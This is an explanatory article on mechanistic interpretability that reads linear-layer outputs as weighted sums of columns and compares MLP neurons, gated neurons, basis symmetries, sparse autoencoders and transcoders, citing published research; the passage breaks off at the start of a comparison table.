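# Reading a linear layer's output as a weighted sum of its columns, and how this compares with sparse autoencoders

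## What does it mean to read a layer's output as a sum of columns?

A linear layer is the most common building block of an artificial neural network. It multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights learned in training, called the weight matrix, to produce a new list, often of a different length. A large language model contains hundreds of these layers. Researchers who study how these models work often write a linear layer's output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of the weight matrix, and then examine each column separately. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a learned set of vectors, produce sums of the same form. Both practices rely on elementary algebra that is true of every linear layer, but they also make assumptions about what the vectors mean, and those assumptions may be wrong.

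### Two ways to multiply

A linear layer computes

y = Wx + b

Here x is the input, a vector of n numbers. W is the weight matrix, with n columns and one row for each output number. The layer adds the same bias vector b for every input.

When we read the layer by rows, each output number is the dot product of x with one row of W, plus one entry of b. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when x and the row have big values in the same places with matching signs, near zero when the products are small or cancel out, and negative when the signs mostly oppose where the values are big. So each row works as a pattern, and each output number measures how strongly x matches it.

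Reading by columns, the same output is

y = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

where w₁ is the first column of W, w₂ the second, and so on. Each input number is now a coefficient, which sets how much of one fixed vector goes into the output. The columns stay the same for every input and only the coefficients change.

Suppose a layer has three inputs, two outputs and no bias. Its columns are (2,0), (0,1) and (−1,1), so its rows are (2,0,−1) and (0,1,1). The input is x = (3,0,1).

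- By rows: the first output is 2×3 + 0×0 + (−1)×1 = 5, and the second is 0×3 + 1×0 + 1×1 = 1.
- By columns: 3×(2,0) + 0×(0,1) + 1×(−1,1) = (6,0) + (0,0) + (−1,1) = (5,1).

Both methods use the same six multiplications but group them differently. *Highlights of Linear Algebra*, a teaching text from MIT, recommends the row method for computing and the column method for understanding. Here, unlike the answer (5,1) alone, the column sum shows that the middle column contributed nothing, the first column added 6 to the first output, and the third subtracted 1 from it.

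The bias can be treated as one more column of the weight matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one can fold a bias into the weights by adding an input that always equals one, and this input is the bias column's coefficient.

However, the output alone does not determine which columns produced it. The input (2.5,1,0) also gives (5,1), this time from the first two columns and none of the third. The same ambiguity arises in any layer with more columns than output numbers, and we know the layer's own coefficients only because we can look at its input.

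### The simplest case: an embedding table

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then turns each token into a vector. Elhage and colleagues write this last step as a matrix multiplication. The input is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else, and the embedding matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary.

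OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its column sum for one token has 50,257 terms, all but one of them zero. The result is a copy of one column. In the small example above, x = (0,0,1) would give (−1,1) in the same way. Programs skip the arithmetic and look up the column, which is why the name "table" is used.

### The sum inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As Elhage and colleagues describe the design, each token has a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding and is added to by a long stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which works on each token's vector separately. Both layers take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it,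 so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token.

The MLP in its older form consists of two linear layers with a nonlinear function f between them:

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

W_in expands the vector, typically to four times as many entries. The function f acts on each entry separately. W_out, the down-projection, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each hidden unit is a neuron and corresponds to one row of W_in and one column of W_out.

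It makes sense to read the first matrix by rows and the second by columns. A neuron's row measures how well the incoming vector matches some pattern, f turns that score into the neuron's activation, and the activation is the coefficient on the neuron's column. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives the best-known description of this pairing, calling the row a key, the column a value, and the activation a "memory coefficient". It also conjectures that each key captures a pattern in the text and each value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. This conjecture is about trained networks and can't be established by algebra alone.

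In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) wrote the MLP's output as this kind of sum and called each term, a coefficient times its column, a sub-update. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so its MLPs add up 36,864 weighted columns for every token. Each column is 768 numbers long, the same as the width of the residual stream, and the coefficients are recomputed for each token.

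The weighted sum is exact, but two complications limit how far one can follow a column once it is in the stream. First, the next MLP is nonlinear, so a column's effect there depends on what else is in the stream. Second, layers normalize the stream before using it as input. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this normalization is a fixed linear step that can be merged into the neighboring weights, but it also divides the whole vector by a number that varies with the input. The same column, added with the same coefficient, can therefore have a larger effect in one context than in another.

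### Gated neurons and negative coefficients

Older MLPs use functions such as ReLU, which turns every negative score into zero, or the smoother GELU, which never falls below about −0.17. Each neuron therefore either adds a multiple of its column to the output or contributes almost nothing. Most recent models use a different kind of neuron, which can also subtract its column.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) replaced the first half of the MLP with a product of two linear layers, one of which passes through a nonlinear function. In the variant called SwiGLU, that function is Swish, which multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The result is close to z for large positive values, approaches zero for large negative ones, and dips to about −0.28 in between. The new MLP has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count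 equal. On held-out text, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use SwiGLU.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the formula for a single neuron. It adds to the residual stream the vector

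Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where w_gate and w_in are the neuron's two input rows and w_out is its column of the down-projection. Everything before w_out is a single number, the neuron's activation. Since w_in · x can be any number, positive or negative, so can the activation. Some sample values:

| Gate score (w_gate · x) | In score (w_in · x) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
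|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | adds the column strongly |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts the column strongly |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | subtracts a little |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | adds a little |

Subtracting a column means adding the opposite vector, which may be the one with a recognizable meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the token "John" both when the context calls for the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when the question is who wrote the last of the four Gospels. It does so only when its activation is negative, so "John" lies along −w_out, and a reader who looked only at +w_out would miss it.

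A neuron's weights don't always reveal whether it will mostly add or subtract its column. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, and found that its column points toward the token "again" while both of its input rows point away from it. Because the two rows are similar, they expected the gate and in scores to share a sign, which would make the activation positive most of the time. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text, the gate score was positive and the in score negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron was subtracting "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Both scores were negative in 17.34% of cases, which makes the product positive, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance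 after "once".

Some neurons mainly subtract. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorted the neurons of 12 language models by how their input and output weights relate. Many detect a direction in the residual stream and either add more of it or remove it. Neurons that add dominate the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while later layers tend more toward removal.

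### Columns in one paper, rows in another

Papers differ on whether they call these vectors columns or rows. The formulas above use column vectors and put the matrix on the left, as in Wx. Shazeer uses row vectors and puts the matrix on the right, as in xW. This transposes every matrix, so the vectors that the layer adds up become the rows of the down-projection, but the network is the same.

Some papers mix the two conventions. Geva and colleagues define their second matrix with one row per neuron but call the value vectors its columns. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) indexes the same vectors as columns in one equation and as rows in another. Readers can identify the right vectors by their length, because the vectors in the sum must have as many entries as the layer's output, which for an MLP is the width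 of the residual stream.

The names of the three matrices in a gated MLP also vary. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls them the gate, up and down projections, while Gerstner and Schütze call the up matrix "in". Ye and colleagues use "gating" for the branch that does not pass through Swish. The coefficient is the product of both branches, so it is the same whichever one is called gating.

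### What would make the sum an interpretation

The column reading is an identity, so it holds whether a network's weights are trained or random. Ye and colleagues measured how much of an MLP's output its own columns and coefficients account for. The result was 100% both in trained models and in a randomly initialized one, so a perfect score is not evidence that the columns mean anything.

To treat the sum as an account of what the network is doing, one has to add three claims.

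- **Each column stands for one concept.** The vector should have an effect that a person can name, such as making words for drinks more likely.
- **Few coefficients matter at once.** A sum of 3,072 terms of similar size would be correct and no help to anyone.
- **The coefficients track the concept.** A column's coefficient should be large when its concept is relevant to the text, and small otherwise.

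The last two claims hold for an embedding table by construction. Exactly one coefficient is nonzero, and it is nonzero exactly when its token is present, so we only need to find out what the column contains. In an MLP, all three claims need evidence, and one can hold while another fails. For example, the "again" neuron in OLMo has a column that is easy to name, but its coefficient is negative most of the time, and Gerstner and Schütze could find no pattern in the text where both of its scores are positive.

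The claim about few coefficients can't usefully be tested by counting the nonzero ones, because a Swish neuron is almost never at exactly zero. Ranking neurons by their coefficients alone doesn't work either, because columns differ in length. For example, doubling a gated neuron's w_in and halving its w_out would double its coefficient without changing the network's behavior. Geva and colleagues therefore rank terms by the size of the coefficient times the length of the column. The goal is to know how many terms one could delete before the model's predictions got worse, and this product is only a proxy for that.

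Whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They tested a close variant of each claim on a 2026 model from the Qwen family: whether the model can do without its weak activations, whether a short description fits a neuron's roles, and whether that description predicts when the neuron will fire. They argue that neurons do well on all three tests, but their claim is looser than one concept per column. They say that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions, and that some neurons respond to unrelated things.

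## Which layers have columns that could mean something on their own?

Whether a layer's columns could mean something on their own depends on whether the network could compute the same function with different columns. In a transformer, this depends on what comes just before the layer. Each column of an embedding table belongs to one token, because the table's inputs are tokens by definition. The MLP's down-projection follows a function that acts on each neuron separately, which almost completely fixes its columns. Most other layers follow only linear steps or a normalization, so we can replace their columns with different ones without changing what the model does.

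### One function, many sets of columns

Take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes. Then

Wx = (W M⁻¹)(M x)

The right-hand side is also a weighted sum of columns. Its columns are those of W M⁻¹, its coefficients are the entries of Mx, and it gives the same output as the original for every x. Multiplying by M is a change of basis, which describes the same vectors in new coordinates.

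Suppose W is the identity matrix, with columns (1,0) and (0,1), and the input is x = (1,1). Let M rotate vectors clockwise by 45 degrees. Rounded to two decimals, the two sums are:

- **Original coordinates:** 1×(1,0) + 1×(0,1) = (1,1).
- **Rotated coordinates:** 1.41×(0.71,0.71) + 0×(−0.71,0.71) = (1,1).

The rotation has reduced two active terms to one. For the input (1,0), it turns one active term into two. So whether a layer's sum is sparse or dense depends on the coordinates we choose and on which inputs occur.

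If the previous layer is also linear, so that x = Vz, we can replace V with MV and W with WM⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M. The output doesn't change, because M⁻¹ and M cancel.

### What a nonlinearity fixes

In an MLP, the function f is applied between the two matrices. The same replacement gives W_out M⁻¹ f(M W_in x), where f keeps M⁻¹ from cancelling M. Suppose f is ReLU and the neurons' scores are (1,−1). ReLU turns them into (1,0), so the MLP outputs the first column of W_out. If we first rotate the scores by the same 45 degrees, they become (0,−1.41), and ReLU turns these into (0,0), from which no later matrix can recover that column.

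*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for each common activation function f, every invertible matrix A that can pass through f, meaning that f(Az) = B f(z) for some invertible matrix B. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only matrices that reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number qualify. These matrices always map neuron axes to neuron axes, and no finite set of other directions has this property.

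Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. An MLP's neurons form such a basis, and the down-projection has one column for each neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows the difference in a very small network. Without a nonlinearity on the hidden layer, one can rotate the hidden activations and the weights together without changing what the model computes. With a ReLU there, one can read the weight matrix neuron by neuron.

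Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with the algebra. Godfrey and colleagues transformed the scores going into one layer's ReLU in a small network with about 87% accuracy, then froze everything up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The later layers adapted much better to a random reordering and rescaling than to a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also reports that retraining could not undo a random rotation, and that the damage was worse in deeper layers.

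A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what each column means, but the columns may not have clear meanings. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in image networks matched a concept from a fixed list, then rotated the coordinates and counted again. Rotation lowered the count in a standard ResNet-50. It didn't lower the count when they removed the ReLU from the measured outputs, and it raised the count in ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point. Both networks without an activation function there had far fewer matching units in any basis. This suggests that a nonlinearity makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons, at least in image models.

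Another training run may align different features with the neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* tested how well the neurons of one network could be paired with those of another. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones.

Gated MLPs without the Swish function are an exception to the rule that the neuron sum is the natural one. Each activation in them is the product of two linear scores, and such a product can be written exactly in other ways. For instance, x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁+x₂)² − ¼(x₁−x₂)², which replaces one neuron's activation with two squared terms. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) splits the whole layer's contribution to any chosen output direction into squares of this kind. On handwritten digits, a handful of these squares per class preserved nearly all of the accuracy.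 The split requires the output to be quadratic in the input, so it isn't exact for the SwiGLU layers that most current models use.

### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

The nonlinearity leaves three small freedoms, and which of them apply depends on the type of MLP.

| MLP type | Reorder neurons | Rescale a neuron | Flip a neuron's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | yes, by any positive factor | no |
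| GELU | yes | no | no |
| SwiGLU | yes | yes, by any nonzero factor | yes |

Neurons can always be reordered without changing what the network computes, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights changes only their indices. For GELU, reordering is the only change of basis that preserves the network's computation, according to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

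Rescaling shifts magnitude between a neuron's input weights and its column. With ReLU, doubling the input weights doubles every positive activation, and halving the column cancels this exactly. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, notes that GELU does not scale this way. GELU turns a score of 1 into 0.84 but a score of 2 into 1.95, which is more than twice as much. In a gated neuron, the score w_in · x is simply multiplied by the gate's activation. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying w_in by any nonzero number and dividing w_out by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged, as long as the gate stays the same.

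If that number is −1, the neuron's activation changes sign and its column reverses direction. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that gated MLPs allow this for every neuron independently. Older MLPs do not, because changing the sign of a score before ReLU or GELU doesn't just change the sign of the result. So whether a gated neuron's activation is positive or negative is partly a matter of convention. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" through negative activations would promote it through positive ones if we flipped the signs of w_in and w_out, and the model would behave identically. The neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream in both versions, so we should interpret that vector.

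The freedom to rescale is one reason to rank terms by coefficient times column length, as Geva and colleagues do. In a ReLU or SwiGLU model, a coefficient of 3 on a column of length 2 and a coefficient of 0.03 on a column of length 200 can be the same neuron written differently. Ignoring activations below 0.1 would keep the neuron in the first version but discard it in the second. GELU models can't be rescaled exactly in this way, but their columns can still differ in length, so the product is still a better measure than the coefficient alone.

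In practice, training doesn't set column lengths arbitrarily. Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduces the freedom to rescale. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 123.8 million parameters. The loss barely changed when training resumed, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher. A column's length therefore affects later training, even where it has no separate effect on the model's current computation.

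### Layers that read the residual stream

The MLP's input matrices, the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the unembedding all take their input from the residual stream, so each has one column per coordinate of the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why these coordinates should be arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps, so one could change the stream's basis and adjust those maps to compensate without changing the function the model computes.

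Normalization complicates this slightly. Many current models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but it interferes with the gains. Sweeney shows that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations that work are reorderings and sign flips. Merging the gains into the weights that follow allows any rotation. *ARO* (2026) points out that the rotation must be the same in every layer, from the embedding to the final output. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which rules out flipping their signs one at a time.

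Sweeney tested these rules on real models. Reordering the stream's coordinates and flipping their signs changed the output scores of Llama-3.1-8B by less than 0.0001. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the scores by as much as 105.8.

Column 17 of W_in gives the effect of coordinate 17 on every neuron's score, but in a rotated copy of the model, coordinate 17 would be a mixture of the old coordinates. The rows of W_in don't have this problem, because a neuron's score is the dot product of its row with the stream, and if both rotate together the score stays the same.

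We can also safely treat a column of the down-projection as a direction, because we can compare it with the rows of later layers that read it. The column's individual entries, though, are coordinates of the residual stream and have no special status. The same is true of the entries of the MLP's output, which may be why Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits, the sets of units behind a particular behavior, are far smaller when built from MLP activations than from MLP outputs.

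### Attention's value and output matrices

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results across tokens, and multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O. The average uses the same weights for every coordinate of the value vectors, and there is no nonlinearity between the two matrices. We can therefore replace W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹, for any invertible M, without changing the head's output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that each head can have its own M.

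Like a column of the down-projection, a column of W_O is added to the stream in proportion to one number, but both the column and the number depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the combination of W_O and W_V can be identified from attention's outputs. A safer way to interpret a head is to study W_O W_V as one matrix, which takes a vector from the stream and returns another.

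### Training can still favor some stream coordinates

In large transformers, a few of the residual stream's coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other, though none should stand out if the coordinates were interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues found such outliers in a 200-million-parameter model, in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tests whether activations favor particular coordinates by measuring kurtosis, which is higher when a set of numbers has more extreme values. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was well above that, and randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the finished model doesn't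 need these particular coordinates, and something in training must have favored them.

LayerNorm was not the cause, since a model whose normalization doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates also had outliers. Limited numerical precision also seemed unlikely. The researchers mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the existing coordinates differently from rotated ones.

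Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about zero with stochastic gradient descent, although the latter took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam is responsible, at least in a small model. It doesn't show that the favored coordinates stand for concepts, and most of the coordinates in the larger model weren't outliers.

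### More columns than dimensions

The down-projection's columns are well defined, but there are too many of them to be linearly independent. In the smallest GPT-2, each layer's down-projection has 3,072 columns, one per neuron, but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. Many of the columns must therefore be weighted sums of others, which leaves at least 2,304 independent ways to adjust the coefficients without changing the output.

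The smallest example has three columns in two dimensions: (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The output (1,1) could come from the first two columns with a coefficient of 1 each, or from the third column alone. Mixtures also work, such as all three columns with a coefficient of 0.5 each.

The network's activations show which neurons produced the output. If the activations are (1,1,0), the first two did, and the third was inactive.

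Linear dependence between columns can mislead us even when we know the coefficients. For example, gated neurons could have activations of 5, 5 and −5 on these three columns, and the terms would sum to zero. Each term would still look large if we measured it by multiplying the size of its coefficient by its column's length.

Someone who sees only the output (1,1) needs an extra rule to choose between the possible sums. A natural rule is to prefer the sum with the fewest terms, but here it would select the third column, which belongs to the only neuron that did not fire.

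## How is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction like a linear layer, and how is it different?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector from inside a network and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned set, its dictionary. The last step of an SAE is a linear layer, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of that layer's columns, just as an MLP's output is. The two differ in where the columns and coefficients come from. An MLP's columns and coefficients belong to the model and produce the MLP's output, whereas an SAE is given only the finished vector. Many different sums could give that vector, so training an SAE requires a rule for preferring some sums over others.

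### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the standard version for an activation vector x is

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list of coefficients, f, most of which should be zero. The decoder turns those coefficients into x̂, an approximation of x. Read by columns, the decoder's output is

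x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where d₁ to d_M are the columns of W_dec. These columns are the dictionary.

As in an MLP, row j of the first matrix determines f_j, the coefficient on column j of the second. But in an SAE the row and the column are directions in the same space, because the output has to match the input. Some SAEs use the same vector for both. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the transposed encoder matrix as the decoder, which halves the number of weights.

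Training adjusts both layers to minimize a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients. The number λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and smaller, fewer nonzero coefficients.

Without the penalty, a wide SAE could copy its input. In two dimensions, for example, an SAE that uses (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) as both its dictionary vectors and its encoder's rows rebuilds every input exactly, but its dictionary contains no information about the data. Extreme sparsity doesn't guarantee a meaningful dictionary either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active vector at a time,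 by filling the space with dictionary vectors.

### From sparse coding to language models

Gao and colleagues trace the idea to 1993, when Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary, one with more vectors than dimensions. In 1996, Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from unlabeled data. Classical methods of this kind search for good coefficients separately for each input.

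An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and researchers began combining autoencoders with sparsity in 2007. The encoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, which makes it practical to process billions of vectors. The earliest applications to language models that Gao and colleagues list date from 2021. The method became popular in 2023 through *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Both groups wanted an alternative to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

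Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 vectors and studied one with 4,096 in detail. They had first tried several classical search methods, but preferred the SAE because it scaled better and because they worried the classical methods might be too strong. There is no known efficient algorithm for finding the sparsest code exactly, so a network can't be doing it in one pass. A powerful search could therefore recover features that the network can't use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so they expected it to be about as good as the model at separating features.

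By mid-2024, the dictionaries were far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million vectors on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million vectors on OpenAI's GPT-4.

### How the penalty chooses a sum

Suppose the dictionary is (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2, all of length 1, and the vector to rebuild is x = (2,1). At least two sets of coefficients, or codes, work perfectly:

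- **Code (2, 1, 0):** 2×(1,0) + 1×(0,1) = (2,1), with an L1 penalty of 3λ.
- **Code (1, 0, √2):** 1×(1,0) + √2×(1,1)/√2 = (2,1), with an L1 penalty of about 2.41λ.

The L1 penalty is lower for the second code. Both codes use two vectors, so a rule that only counted active vectors would rank them equally. The sum selected by the L1 penalty, or by any such rule, may not be the one that the network used to build x.

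The encoder may also fail to find the code with the lowest penalty. With the same dictionary, the lowest-penalty exact codes for (2,0) and (0,2) leave the third vector off, and the one for (1,1) uses only the third vector. No ReLU encoder can produce all three. The third vector's score is a linear function of x plus a constant, and (1,1) lies halfway between (2,0) and (0,2), so its score is the average of theirs. To leave the third vector off for (2,0) and (0,2), both of their scores must be zero or negative. The average is then zero or negative too, so the third vector is also off for (1,1). A search method would find the right code immediately. This limit comes with using an encoder that takes little compute, although Bricken and colleagues argue that a network's own MLPs face a similar one.

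Using an L1 penalty also requires controlling the length of the columns. If we halve every coefficient and double every column, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls by half. Training could repeat this indefinitely and make the penalty ineffective. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column's length at 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and penalize each coefficient multiplied by the length of its column. Geva and colleagues use the same product to rank the terms of an MLP.

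### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small even when the SAE has chosen the right vectors. Take a single dictionary vector of length 1 and an input that is exactly twice that vector. If λ is 0.4, the loss is

(2 − f)² + 0.4f

The slope of the loss is −2(2 − f) + 0.4, which is zero at f = 1.8. The loss is 0.76 there and 0.80 at the correct value, 2, so training pushes f below the correct value. For a single vector, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the coefficient, or sets it to zero if it would have been smaller than λ/2. Conmy gives the same example with λ = 1, where the loss is lowest at 1.5 instead of 2.

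Researchers call this effect shrinkage. Gao and colleagues measured it by holding a trained SAE's decoder and choice of active vectors fixed and optimizing only the sizes of the coefficients. In ReLU SAEs the coefficients tended to grow, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them.

One remedy is to choose the vectors and estimate their coefficients separately. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) gave the encoder a separate part for each job and applied the L1 penalty only to the part that chooses the vectors. In typical settings, their SAEs needed half as many active vectors as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction.

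Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss can be the squared error alone. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) had introduced this method. When Gao and colleagues repeated the coefficient test on TopK SAEs, they found no systematic shrinkage.

A TopK encoder keeps only the k highest scores, so whether it uses a vector depends on the other vectors' scores. This lets it produce codes that a ReLU encoder cannot. In the small example, let k be 1 and use the dictionary vectors as the encoder's rows. The scores for (2,0) are 2, 0 and 1.41, so the encoder keeps the first vector. The scores for (1,1) are 1, 1 and 1.41, so it keeps the third. Both reconstructions are exact. However, the same SAE reconstructs (2,1) as (1.5,1.5), because an exact reconstruction needs two dictionary vectors and k is 1. Gao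 and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly k vectors for every token is probably not ideal. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps the TopK step in SAEs for vision models, but adds two sparsity penalties on the coefficients before that step.

JumpReLU lets the number of active vectors vary. It sets scores below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose an encoder score is 3 when a feature is present and varies between −0.5 and 0.5 when it's absent. ReLU would keep the positive noise. Subtracting 0.5 from every score first would remove the noise but also reduce the feature's coefficient to 2.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the noise and keeps the 3.

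*Jumping Ahead* pairs this encoder with an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active vector, regardless of the size of its coefficient. The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly changes nothing for a given input unless a score lies right beside it, so the usual gradient is zero. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, and one can estimate its slope from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than gated ones with the same number of active vectors, and at least as accurately as TopK.

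All of these variants change how the SAE computes its coefficients, but the decoder is the same linear layer in each.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

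where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z₁ to z_M are its coefficients. They trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two models from the Pythia family, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

They wanted to solve a problem with tracing computations through SAEs. An SAE can describe the vector before an MLP and the vector after it, but between the two are thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A feature for Polish surnames might help activate a later feature on one sentence but not on another, because the neurons in between are in a different state. Testing one sentence at a time therefore can't establish how the two features relate in general.

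With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of one unit on a later one has a simple formula:

coefficient of the earlier unit × (its decoder column · the later unit's encoder row)

If the earlier coefficient is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier unit adds 1.5 to the later unit's score. The coefficient changes with the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection for all inputs. The earlier unit can also affect the later one through attention, which Dunefsky and colleagues handle separately, and normalization can rescale the result.

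They use the same idea to find which tokens directly activate a unit, by taking the dot product of its encoder row with every token's embedding. For one unit in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers could see that these are the ends of European surnames, mostly Polish, without looking at any text that activated the unit. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the method to models trained on data from biological cells.

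The formula would work just as well for an MLP's own neurons, since each neuron also has a fixed column, which is multiplied by the fixed rows of later neurons. A transcoder's advantage is that fewer units should be active at once, which leaves fewer connections to follow. The size of this advantage depends on how sparse the neurons already are and how accurate the transcoder is.

A cross-layer transcoder extends the design to several MLPs. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder column for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. For example, the predicted output of the fifth MLP is a sum of columns with coefficients from the first five layers. If several MLPs in a row add to the same feature, one unit can account for all of their contributions.

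### The three sums compared

| | MLP | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
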